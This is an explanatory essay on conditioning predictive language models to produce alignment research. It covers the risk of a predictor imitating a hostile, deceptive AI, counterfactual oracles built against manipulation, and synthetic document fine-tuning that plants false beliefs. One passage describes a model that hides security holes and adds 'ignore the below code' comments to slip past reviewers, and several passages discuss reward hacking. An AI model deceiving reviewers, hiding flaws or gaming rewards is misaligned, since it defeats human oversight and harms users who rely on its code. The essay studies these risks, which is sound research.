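Adam Jermyn (2022) described an especially bold version in *Conditioning Generative Models*. His prompt describes a history in which humanity, in the year 2000, bans research on more capable machine learning and restricts chips with more than 10,000 transistors, a limit that the processor of the first IBM personal computer already exceeded. Humanity spends 2% of its income on alignment, and these arrangements last for 2,000 years. In the year 4000, researchers publish a textbook that explains how to align an AI far more capable than people, with proofs that the methods work. Over the next century, proof-checking machines verify the book, and independent researchers read it and find it correct. The prompt ends with "The contents of the textbook are:", and the model writes the textbook.

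Jermyn accepts that this world is improbable, but thinks that is hard to avoid because nobody knows how to describe a probable world in detail. To catch mistakes, he would generate several textbooks from slightly different histories, compare them, and check the proofs on his own machines.

He also admits that the plan depends on the model staying accurate whatever you condition it on. If it doesn't, or if it can't simulate long periods, he thinks most of the exciting uses become much less plausible. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this accuracy, because a low average loss barely constrains a model's predictions after a very rare opening.

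In 2023, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues turned the idea into a general strategy. They want a predictor to produce the most useful work that people could plausibly write, now or in the future, in a world without powerful AI. For example, you could show the model a researcher starting a project and ask for the report a year later, so that it has to fill in the year's work. Alignment is their main example, but they think the same method and difficulties apply to any equally hard task.

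### Why predict people instead of asking an assistant

A predictor ranks continuations by how likely they are, not by how well they achieve a goal. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) illustrates this with a request for a lot of paperclips. A powerful system built to maximise paperclips might turn everything within reach into them, whereas a predictor would describe someone buying them at a shop, because that is how people usually get paperclips. A predictor's output therefore tends to stay close to the world in its training text.

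Hubinger and colleagues also expect it to be easier to train a system that really pursues prediction than one that pursues more complicated human aims, because predicting what comes next is a simple objective. They think training on text alone is relatively unlikely to produce a system that only pretends to be a predictor.

They consider it much riskier to ask a model to play an AI assistant, as most people do now, because the model then predicts what an AI system would write, and nobody knows whether that system is safe. They expect text by people, even unusual people, to be fairly safe.

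In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger et al. call conditioning the safest known way to get work at or slightly above human level from language models. They don't think it can safely produce text that no conceivable group of humans could write, because the most likely author of such a text would be an AI.

### Other explanations of the same text

The user wants the model to continue the prompt with a correct solution written by human researchers, but several other kinds of document could begin the same way.

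An article can claim a solution without containing one. Hubinger and colleagues gave a GPT-3.5 model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote an article explaining that there is no single solution. This was a good prediction, since nobody could have written a real solution at the time. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution and a set of principles. The label had changed the kind of document, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that they couldn't tell whether the text was the model's best attempt. (Each result is a single sample, the first they generated, and the model had received some post-training.)

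Suppose the training text contains 1,000 proposed solutions to alignment, all of them wrong, and the model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the next one being right. It will then almost always write a wrong one, even if it has learned enough to write a better one.

A commenter on Jermyn's post pointed out that his prompts have this weakness too. A company could announce that it has solved alignment when it is wrong or an AI has misled it. Jermyn allows conditioning only on observations, such as newspaper reports of a solution, because he sees no way to condition on the solution being real.

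The document could also be a parody. Hubinger and colleagues note that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would work equally well as the title of an April Fools' post.

The document could also be a prompt. A history of a 2,000-year ban on AI research, ending just before the text of a textbook, looks a lot like something a person wrote to get a textbook out of a language model. The most likely continuation might then be more instructions. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a user can disguise a prompt well enough to prevent this, because some facts are easy to check and very hard to fake. For example, nobody has published the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number issued as a challenge to codebreakers. A document from the future might contain them, and anyone could check them by multiplying, but a user can't supply them.

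Instead, they hope that a model will learn to continue even an obvious prompt as if the events in it had happened. They think this is plausible but depends on inductive bias. Developers have a commercial reason to solve the problem, since a model that only writes longer prompts is of little use.

Finally, an AI could have written the document. Hubinger and colleagues had a GPT-3.5 model write an essay about the future of AI, at a setting that always selects the most probable token. The essay ended by attributing itself to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author at the beginning instead, the model named Sophia. The model's post-training may have made it more likely to name an AI as the author, so this is weak evidence that the essay's text had that effect.

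### A superb game of chess

Hubinger and colleagues use chess to explain how asking a predictor for excellent work can make an AI author more likely. If you condition on an exceptionally strong game played in 1990, the players were probably exceptional humans, whereas the players of an equally strong game in 2022 were almost certainly computers.

Suppose people played 1,000 games of that standard in 1990 and computers played 10, while in 2022 people played 2,000 and computers played 20 million. The odds that a given game of that standard was played by people fall from 100:1 to 1:10,000, even though the games are equally good and people played twice as many.

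A solution to alignment could also come from an AI. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a deceptive AI, which might publish a false solution so that anyone who followed it would build a system that serves the AI's aims. The predictor's imitation of that AI could be untrustworthy even if the predictor is less capable. They compare the predictor to a human researcher trying as hard as possible to write what a hostile superintelligence would write. You wouldn't trust that researcher's advice, even though they have only human abilities.

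The training text doesn't need to contain examples of such an AI either. A model that assigns a small probability to one existing will raise that probability after a prompt that human researchers were unlikely to satisfy. The following invented numbers show how quickly this can happen.

| Request | Probability that humans produce the text | Probability that an AI does | Odds for human authorship |
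|---|---|---|---|
| A competent survey of the field | 10^−2 | 10^−7 | 100,000 to 1 |
| An important advance | 10^−5 | 10^−7 | 100 to 1 |
| A complete solution within a year | 10^−9 | 10^−7 | 1 to 100 |

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) explicitly assumes that a hostile AI could work out which conditions people would put in their prompts and arrange the world to meet them. Under this assumption, the probability that the AI produces the text stays constant, because it is just the probability that the AI exists. If humans would satisfy the condition with probability x, conditioning on it multiplies the odds of a hostile AI by 1/x.

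A commenter on that post thought that choosing the condition at random would help. If the AI has to guess which of ten plans you will ask for, it satisfies the condition only a tenth of the time, so the odds of a hostile AI are multiplied by a factor ten times smaller. Someone replied with an example showing that you can do equally well without randomising. Suppose there are four mutually exclusive plans, each with a probability of 1/8. Choosing one at random gives a factor of (1/4)/(1/8) = 2 in favour of the AI. Conditioning on "one of the four plans happens", which has a probability of 1/2, also gives a factor of 2. The benefit comes from making the condition less specific. The person who replied still wanted a proper proof before abandoning the idea of randomising.

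### Plausible requests and useful ones

The table shows the dilemma in the proposal. The predictor returns ordinary work, which researchers would soon produce anyway, when the request is one that humans could easily satisfy. If they are very unlikely to produce what is requested, the output comes from whatever strange world best explains the text.

Changing the date doesn't remove the dilemma. If the model writes as if from the present, you can get only what somebody could plausibly write now. If it writes as if from the future, human researchers have had more time, but AI systems have also had more time to appear and write things. GPT-3.5's judgements of newspapers with future dates also suggest that a model may treat a future date as a sign of fiction.

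Jermyn's ban is meant to keep AI out of the future. But if the ban has an even chance of surviving each century, its chance of lasting twenty centuries is 2^−20, or about one in a million, and the rest of the prompt can only lower that probability. The ban also starts in 2000, so it contradicts what the training text describes after that year. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model might treat a description of a past that never happened as fiction, or as the work of a deceptive AI.

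They consider other events that would slow AI down, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories, or a nuclear war that enough alignment researchers survive. These events lower the chance of somebody building a powerful AI during the simulated years. However, they don't lower the chance that a hostile AI already exists and has faked the evidence, and each makes it less likely that humans produced that evidence. The prior probability of such an AI already existing therefore limits how unlikely any condition about the future can usefully be. The model's estimate of a condition's probability also matters more than the user's. If a user considers a war a mild assumption but the model gives it almost no chance, the request is much less probable under the model than the user realizes.

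*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* gives a rule for how improbable a condition can be. Its probability should never be lower than the prior odds of a hostile AI multiplied by the odds that your best alternative plan would succeed. If the odds of a hostile AI are 10^−7 and the other plan has a 10% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 9, the limit is about 10^−8. At that limit, nine runs in ten would give you the hostile AI's text, which matches the alternative plan's failure rate. The rule makes sense only if you believe that failing to solve alignment would be as disastrous as being deceived. The post doesn't recommend going anywhere near the limit.

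You can reduce the risk by requesting the solution in parts. Suppose the probability that humans write a complete solution is 10^−9, and the solution consists of three independent parts, each with a probability of 10^−3. If you request each part in a separate run, the odds that a human wrote it are 10,000 to 1, and the chance that the hostile AI wrote at least one of the three is about 0.03%. If you request the whole solution at once, the chance that the hostile AI wrote it is 99%.

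Splitting the research across separate runs only works if the parts don't build on each other. If you put the result of one run into the next prompt, you are conditioning the model on a year of research having appeared overnight, and the small probabilities multiply again. Much research has to be done in sequence, so you probably couldn't split all of it this way.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest asking for less. You could list conditions in order of decreasing likelihood, measure the quality of the results for each, and stop when it no longer improves. Past that point, harder requests make the model more likely to predict an AI author but don't improve the work. Similarly, the advice for Decision Transformers is to ask for a high return that is still plausible given the data.

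### Hostile hypotheses in a prior

Commenters on Jermyn's post discussed whether an improbable future needs a hostile explanation. One was nervous about simulating unlikely worlds because "the solomonoff prior is malign".

Solomonoff's mixture favours short programs, and the worry is that a short program can describe a universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings eventually develop. They might realise that somebody is using such a prior to make predictions. They could then produce data that match the observations until their program is trusted, and change the predictions when something important depends on them. The length of their program does not depend on how strange the question is, so they have more influence on the predictions as the ordinary explanations become less probable.

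The commenter applied this to a world that has outlawed simulations. Jermyn (or someone else defending the plan) had imagined a society that solves alignment even though it has a powerful religion that distrusts computers. The commenter thought it more likely that a deceptive AI had taken over a few years earlier and was staging odd events so that people like Jermyn would simulate it. If today's world very rarely leads to a certain future, most of that future's probability may come from a different past.

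The reply was that description length is irrelevant. The model's prior depends on its enormous training text, so it should give higher probability to things that are likely in the world than to things with short descriptions. The reply's other objection was that it's unclear why an AI that stages odd events should be more likely than people who happen to behave oddly.

The reply is right about the Solomonoff prior, since no network computes it, but the commenter's conclusion doesn't depend on that prior. It only requires an explanation that fits every condition almost equally well. An AI that deceives everyone could be that explanation, and a model could learn about such an AI from novels and discussions like this one. Whether it is more likely than odd human behaviour depends on the probabilities, and neither side gave any. If the AI has a probability of 10^−7, a strange religion with a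 probability of 10^−4 is far more likely, but a 2,000-year ban with several further conditions is probably less likely.

### A milder difference in the world

Hubinger and colleagues mention a reply to their own argument in a footnote. A request for extraordinarily good alignment research might lead the model to assume that the field is further along, which would limit how improbable the human explanation can get.

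Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a world in which alignment research began decades earlier and employs far more people, and a 1% chance that such a world produces the requested text. The probability of getting the text this way is 10^−6. In the table, the complete solution had a probability of 10^−9 of coming from a human and 10^−7 of coming from a hostile AI. Including this world raises the odds of human authorship from 1:100 to 10:1.

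The reply works only if the prompt is compatible with the milder world. A prompt that names today's laboratories, or combines next year's date with this year's news, rules out most worlds in which the field is decades ahead. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* recommends the broadest condition that would still produce the outcome you want, for much the same reason.

### More observations

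Hubinger and colleagues think that fiction and jokes are a minor problem, because added observations can rule them out. But more observations can also make a hostile AI a more likely explanation relative to a real solution. Suppose each independent review has a probability of 1 in 11 if the solution is real, 1 in 10,000 if it is a parody, and 1 if a hostile AI is arranging events. Each review would then be evidence against a parody, but also evidence for a hostile AI over a real solution.

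| Observations in the prompt | Real human solution | Parody | Hostile AI | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 10^−5 | 10^−3 | 10^−7 | 1% |
| One review | 10^−6 | 10^−7 | 10^−7 | 83% |
| Two reviews | 10^−7 | 10^−11 | 10^−7 | 50% |
| Three reviews | 10^−8 | 10^−15 | 10^−7 | 9% |

The first review helps a lot because it nearly rules out the parody explanation. After that, each review makes the human explanation less probable without changing the probability of the AI explanation.

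Jermyn suggests testing the simulated researcher's ability rather than relying only on the prompt's claims. His prompt describes Alice, the world's best alignment researcher, who has solved 47 open problems, with proofs confirmed by three programs and seven human experts. You then ask her for some of the proofs and check them yourself. This would expose a simulated researcher who is merely overconfident, but a deceptive one could still supply correct proofs.

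If the answer were a machine-checkable proof, it might not matter who wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues think this is unlikely to work, because we know how to verify almost none of what we would want from a powerful AI. They also expect any checking system to have weaknesses, particularly if a person reads the output.

A computer-checked proof can mislead even without a hostile author, as an incident in 2026 showed. OpenAI had published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It came with a formal version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models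 may have found two different proofs. Still, the check didn't guarantee that the written proof was correct. A textbook on alignment would be harder to check, because someone would also have to judge whether its formal definition of "aligned" matches what people want.

### A model that holds no such hypotheses

A real language model might not weigh up explanations at all. When Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues also published their paper as a series of forum posts, a reader questioned their picture of a model that infers hidden facts about the world from its prompt. One of the researchers replied that they didn't expect a network to do this literally, and that the picture was a way of thinking about how a predictor might work.

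Under Jermyn's post, another commenter doubted that a model would simulate 2,000 years of history, since AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. If the invented history only stimulates the model's imagination, the commenter saw no reason to think it safer than asking for the textbook directly. The reply was that "simulation" only meant that the model predicts observations as if they came from a simulation, and that a model trained to predict text won't necessarily answer a direct question truthfully.

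If this objection is right, the deceptive AI is less likely to appear, but the case for the plan is also weaker. Jermyn's textbook would be useful only if something in the model did the work of 2,000 years of research, or found a shortcut to the same result. A model that only recombines what it has read about alignment would write a plausible textbook in the style of today's papers, much as GPT-2 described COVID-19 as a flu. A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* similarly argued that a "superhuman alignment researcher" is so unlike anyone in the training text that we shouldn't expect the simulation to fail in the ways a person would.

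The risk of deception depends on how well the model can infer who might have written a text, while getting a solution requires a model that can do the research. A future model might be able to make that inference but not do the research, since it's easier to guess that a deceptive AI wrote a textbook than to solve alignment.

### Research that AI systems wrote in 2026

In 2023, an AI was unlikely to be the author of an important research result, but in mathematics that has changed. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results and including solutions to hundreds of open questions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000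 problems, and that most results came from one fixed procedure and used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by the paid ChatGPT Pro service.

Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI, have reported advances. In 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* article, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an AI model. The page also mentions a report that researchers have verified the proof, but this is a second-hand account.

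OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts because of errors within 24 hours of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but he thinks some contain errors that may be serious.

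Even so, the release changes the odds as computers changed them in chess. Suppose that in one month human mathematicians settled 30 open problems of a certain importance and AI systems settled 300. If a manuscript from that month solves such a problem, the odds are 10 to 1 that an AI wrote it. A base model trained on this text would probably continue an outstanding proof as if an AI had written it, unless the prompt contained evidence of a human author.

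An AI author doesn't have to be hostile, though. In the earlier table, the complete solution has a probability of 10^−9 of coming from a human and 10^−7 of coming from a hidden hostile AI. If an ordinary commercial system could now produce it with probability 10^−4, the hidden AI's share of the total probability falls from 99% to about 0.1%.

The remaining danger depends on how many ordinary AI systems would deceive their readers. If one in a hundred would, the deceptive ones produce the text with probability 10^−6, ten times the hidden AI's probability. Hubinger and colleagues foresaw this difficulty. If the AI systems that a predictor imitates are trustworthy, using the predictor is probably safe, but people would then have had less to fear from AI in the first place.

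It also isn't clear how much the mathematical results bear on alignment. OpenAI asked its model to solve a problem, without inventing a world in which human mathematicians had solved it. Answers in mathematics can often be checked, but alignment has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Even a correct solution may be hard to use if nobody can follow it. The number theorist Dongryul Kim, quoted by 72news.ru, said he didn't know whether anyone yet understood OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

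Someone who still wants human authors could remove AI-written text from the training data, which Hubinger and colleagues also discuss. The manuscripts are easy to remove because OpenAI labelled them, but much other AI-written text has no label. If some of it stays in the data, they no longer support the rule that the author is always human. A model trained only on text from before AI systems wrote research would avoid this problem but have much less alignment research to learn from.

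## Making the improbable event common in training

The plans for getting alignment research out of a predictor leave the model unchanged and rely on finding a better prompt. Developers can also change the training data so that the condition is no longer rare. If the condition holds in one training document in a hundred instead of one in a million, the ε/p(E) limit on a predictor's excess loss after the condition falls from the earlier example's 100,000 nats to 10.

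The limit measures the distance to whatever distribution the training documents come from, so the source of the extra documents matters. Developers can cause the event and record what happens, or have someone write about it as if it had happened.

### Hiding an oracle's answer

An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. Suppose investors read an oracle's prediction of a company's profit, and their reaction changes the profit. You might want to know what the profit would have been if nobody had read a prediction, but somebody always does, so the oracle has no data on that case.

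Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, also worried that a very capable oracle would choose answers that manipulate its readers, for example into giving it more control. Their *counterfactual oracle* deals with both problems:

1. The oracle gives a number o as its prediction of some quantity F.
2. With a small probability, a random draw triggers an *erasure*. A machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the true value of F, and gives the oracle a score such as −(F − o)².
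3. Otherwise, the machine gives the oracle a score of zero and switches it off. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle receives the score −(F − o)² only in an erasure, and the average of this score is highest when o equals the average of F. Its best strategy is therefore always to report the average of F given that nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because its score is already zero by the time anyone reads the answer.

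Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network and 26 fictional companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw a prediction. A published prediction changed the profit to 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, a published prediction of 6 led to a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network learned only from episodes in which its prediction was hidden. Its error fell to zero on those episodes but stayed above zero on published predictions, because it kept predicting what would happen if nobody read them. An oracle that learned from published predictions could have been exactly right by predicting 10.5 for this company, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, but only because people had read the prediction.

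The hidden episodes are real data about the rare condition, and they are a fair sample because they are chosen at random. If people hid the answers only when markets were calm, the oracle would learn about calm markets instead.

Collecting these data is slow because the oracle learns only from episodes that end in an erasure. If 1% of episodes end this way, it needs about 100 times as many episodes as it would if it learned from all of them. A task that takes 2,000 scored predictions would then take about 200,000 episodes. Raising the erasure rate to 10% reduces this to 20,000, but users then lose one answer in ten.

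The designers must also be able to carry out the hidden case in full. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to test it even when nobody has seen the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as two copies of the world, and the oracle's score comes only from the copy in which nobody reads the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) changes the design so that erasures happen only in the model of the world that the system plans with. Users then lose no answers, but the prediction presumably depends on how well that model describes a world without readers, and there would be no episodes with hidden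 answers to correct the model.

Like an agent that has to explore, the counterfactual oracle learns about a condition by making it happen. This method can't be used to learn about wars, because nobody can start one in 1% of episodes.

### Training on invented documents

When nobody can stage an event, developers can have a language model write the missing documents about it. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they generate thousands of texts that treat a claim as true, then train a model on them as if they were more of its original training text.

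Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, described Anthropic's version of this method. It starts from a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model condenses this into key facts, lists kinds of documents that might mention them, such as news articles or textbook chapters, and writes and revises the documents. The researchers usually trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents, and they tried 12 false claims:

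- Four were about events after the model's training cutoff. One was that a plane that crashed in South Korea in December 2024 had landed safely.
- Four were about earlier events. One was that a judge had upheld Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, which she had actually struck down.
- Four were plainly false. They included the claims that gravity follows an inverse-cube law and that the results of arithmetic depend on where you are.

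Wang and colleagues say that a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts. After training, the models usually chose the false version in multiple-choice questions and used it in their own answers. In the strictest test, a model read descriptions of both the true world and the false one and reasoned about which was more likely. Scores fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. A model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse-cube law to solve a physics problem, but it identified the claim as false when it saw both versions.

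In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison with 24 false claims. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on one claim at a time, mixing 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages, along with a short marker at the start of each synthetic document, made the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. The synthetic text for one claim came to about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to generate.

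The researchers compared training on documents with two other methods. Editing the network's parameters directly mostly failed. Stating the claim in a system prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions, worked when the model only had to apply the claim, for example when it wrote code for an oven after being told that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. But prompted models often gave up the claim when another model argued against it for four rounds, or when the researchers told them to answer from common sense and first principles. Models trained on documents usually kept it.

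Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of falsehood in a model's internal state. They put 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller Llama model and trained a simple classifier to separate true statements from false ones, testing it each time on a subject it hadn't seen.

| Type of false claim | Example | Under pressure | Did the classifier detect the claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly held | None |
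| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly held | Two of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | All |
| Plainly false | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Often gave way | All |

The classifier may have picked up something other than disbelief. For example, the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

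A claim's prior probability predicted fairly well whether the training would work. Slocum and colleagues measured it as the probability the model gave, before this training, to the false option in multiple-choice questions. It accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's own rating of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well.

An ideal Bayesian would also be harder to convince of implausible claims. Forty thousand documents can exist because the claim is true or because somebody invented them all. Suppose the second explanation has a prior of 10^−6 for any given claim. If Indonesia's withdrawal has a prior of 10^−2, the odds are 10,000 to 1 that it happened. If inverse-cube gravity has a prior of 10^−12, the odds are a million to one that somebody invented the documents. More documents wouldn't change the odds in either case,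 because they are equally likely under both explanations.

The trained models differ from the ideal on this last point. Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and belief in plainly false claims kept growing as Slocum and colleagues added more documents. Training adjusts the parameters to make the documents more probable, whether or not the network represents why they exist.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) cites later studies in which the method damaged models' capabilities and made their preferences less coherent, although Wang and colleagues had found little effect on capabilities. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried the method on a harder problem. Models that learn to *reward hack*, or get high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, sometimes begin to misbehave in unrelated ways. Training on synthetic documents didn't prevent this, and it may have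 strengthened the model's existing association between reward hacking and other misbehaviour. The documents did work in a control experiment with a different concept, and the researchers can't yet explain the difference. They trained on a limited scale, so a bigger or better-designed set of documents might work better.

### Where the invented details come from

Even if a model fully believes the documents, they may be wrong about the event's consequences. The process starts from a long description partly because a bare claim leaves too much open. For example, Slocum and colleagues ask whether inverse-cube gravity would change the length of the year or whether something would keep it the same. Someone has to choose an answer, and the model learns that answer whether or not it is right.

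Suppose that in 2019 developers wanted a model to simulate a pandemic and had another language model write 40,000 documents about one. If schools closed in 10% of those documents but would close in 90% of real pandemics of that kind, training on the documents would move the model's estimate towards 10%, and adding more would move it closer. Making pandemics common in training tightens the ε/p(E) limit, but the limit then applies to the model's error relative to the invented documents. The model that wrote them had no data on such a pandemic either, so its guesses came from its own prior.

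Synthetic documents can teach a model real information if whoever writes them has that information. Wang and colleagues found that synthetic documents about true events after a model's training cutoff taught it about those events as well as real documents did, and sometimes better, but whoever described the events already knew what had happened.

Guesses are enough for some purposes. A safety researcher who wants to know how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking its code needs the model to accept that claim, and can then observe what it does. Wang and colleagues used a system prompt to tell a model to hide security holes in code. They also trained it on documents claiming that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model sometimes added these comments, which could help people find the holes, even though it recognised the claim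 as false when it considered the question directly. Putting the claim in the system prompt also worked, so this test didn't need the training.

Training a model on invented text about AI systems can also change how the model itself behaves. Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary results in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, where they trained a model on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to reward hack but contain no examples of it. Depending on the documents, the model reward hacked more or less than before. A model trained on stories about how AI systems would act in a crisis might likewise start to act that way, which would make it hard to use as a neutral simulator of the crisis.

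### Dates, order and filtering

Real documents don't have this problem, so Hubinger and colleagues considered ways to arrange them that would make a model predict the future rather than assume a page dated 2050 was written today.

Developers could train a model on documents in date order. They usually shuffle the documents, so a model may train on a history of a war before it trains on the first reports. In date order, it would have to predict each period's text from earlier text alone, so a request about next month would resemble its training tasks. It would also learn from surprises that actually happened and their consequences, which invented documents can't provide.

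The drawback is that a model gets either few forecasts or short ones. Dividing 25 years of text into yearly blocks gives 24 steps forward. Daily blocks give more than 9,000, but each is only a day long. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers might extend a model's reach from short intervals to longer ones, but they think it less likely that the model would do this without further work. Rare events would also remain rare in the training data, because 25 years of news may contain only one or two pandemics.

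They propose labeling documents with a date and web address at random points in the text. A user could then check what date and address the model assigns to any passage by opening a label after it and letting the model fill it in. Developers could still use false labels in tests, as long as none appear in training.

More accurate date labels work further into the future. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 10^−4 to its training data including a genuine page from next year, 10^−9 to it including a genuine page from 2050, and 10^−6 to it including a page mislabelled with either one of those dates. The odds are then 100 to 1 that a page dated next year is genuine, but 1,000 to 1 that a page dated 2050 is mislabelled. If careful labelling reduces the probability of a mislabelled page to 10^−10, the odds are 10 to 1 that the page dated 2050 is genuine. The model still has no data from 2050,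 so anything it writes for that date is an extrapolation.

Sutradhar and Roger came closest to testing labels when they put a claim in a metadata slot before each training document. For example, the claim that a space probe had found in December 2026 that Jupiter's Great Red Spot was gone came before an enthusiast's farewell to the storm. They included some documents with true claims so that the slot wouldn't indicate that a claim was false. They also had to keep the learning rate low, because at higher rates the model accepted the claims even without the slot.

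When a new claim was put in the slot, the trained model in one case invented supporting details and called the true account outdated. On questions about a claim's consequences, it relied on the claim nearly as often as models trained separately on each claim, except for events after its cutoff. Its belief was also weaker when users pushed back.

The model's behaviour looks more like imitation of the labelled documents than prediction. Language models wrote all the training documents, and the researchers scored whether the model went along with a claim. They did not compare its output with what happened after a real event. A test of prediction would use labelled real news and compare the model's continuations with later news.

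Developers can also filter out text that contradicts the condition. If they wanted a model to simulate a world that had banned AI research in 2000, they could delete all later text about such research. Developers of vintage models use a cruder filter, which removes all text written after a chosen date.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that filtering the training data works only if the model doesn't start predicting the filter's effects. Newspapers from 2015 that review phones that understand speech but never mention machine learning look edited. The model might learn that certain topics never appear in print, rather than that nobody works on them. Filtering also removes evidence against the ban without adding information about it, so the model still has to rely on its prior to predict what researchers would have done under the ban.

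### Conditions that a prompt can't express

A prompt fixes particular tokens, usually the first ones in a document. Many conditions, such as "this story contains no violence", don't have that form. If you write that sentence at the top of a story, you condition only on the story beginning with that claim, and a violent story might begin that way too.

You could generate many stories and keep those that qualify. If one in a thousand does, this takes about a thousand attempts per story. Hubinger and colleagues count fine-tuning as another way to condition a model. Developers give each text x a reward r(x) and train the model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty of β times its divergence from the base model. If the base model gives x the probability π(x), the best possible result is

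π′(x) = π(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / (a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1)

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with π as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the probability of the evidence. Suppose 10% of a base model's stories are non-violent, and the reward is 1 for those stories and 0 for the rest. With β = 0.2, the odds of a non-violent story rise from 1:9 by a factor of e^5, or about 148, which gives a probability of 94%. With β = 0.1, the probability is 99.96%. As β shrinks towards zero, the result approaches exact conditioning.

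Ideal fine-tuning multiplies the probability of every non-violent story by the same factor, so their proportions don't change. If two-thirds of them were romances before fine-tuning, two-thirds still are. When the training data hardly cover a condition, the proportions among the qualifying texts come from the base model's inductive bias, and ideal fine-tuning preserves them.

Fine-tuning also needs examples to reward. Developers could reward any text that begins with the two prime factors of RSA-2048, and the formula would still define a conditional distribution. But the model would almost never produce such a text by chance, so there would be practically no examples to reward.

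Even when the training succeeds, the condition may be ambiguous. Suppose developers reward news stories that readers rate as cheerful. The fine-tuned model could write as if from a world where people treat one another well, or one where newspapers suppress bad news. Stories from either world would earn the reward, but a report of a factory fire would be very different in each.

The model's earlier training can determine which of these readings it learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a *model spec*, a developer's statement of how its model should behave, before the usual fine-tuning. Models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if their documents had discussed different specs.

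Training documents can also condition a model on something other than what the developer intended. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* trained the model on documents that described Qwen3 as believing a false claim. Afterwards, the model acted as if it believed the claim only when its system prompt called it Qwen3. The effect was smaller when the false belief could harm the user. The training had taught the model about a character who is wrong about the world, so a user who wanted it to simulate a world where the claim is true would have got that character's mistakes instead.
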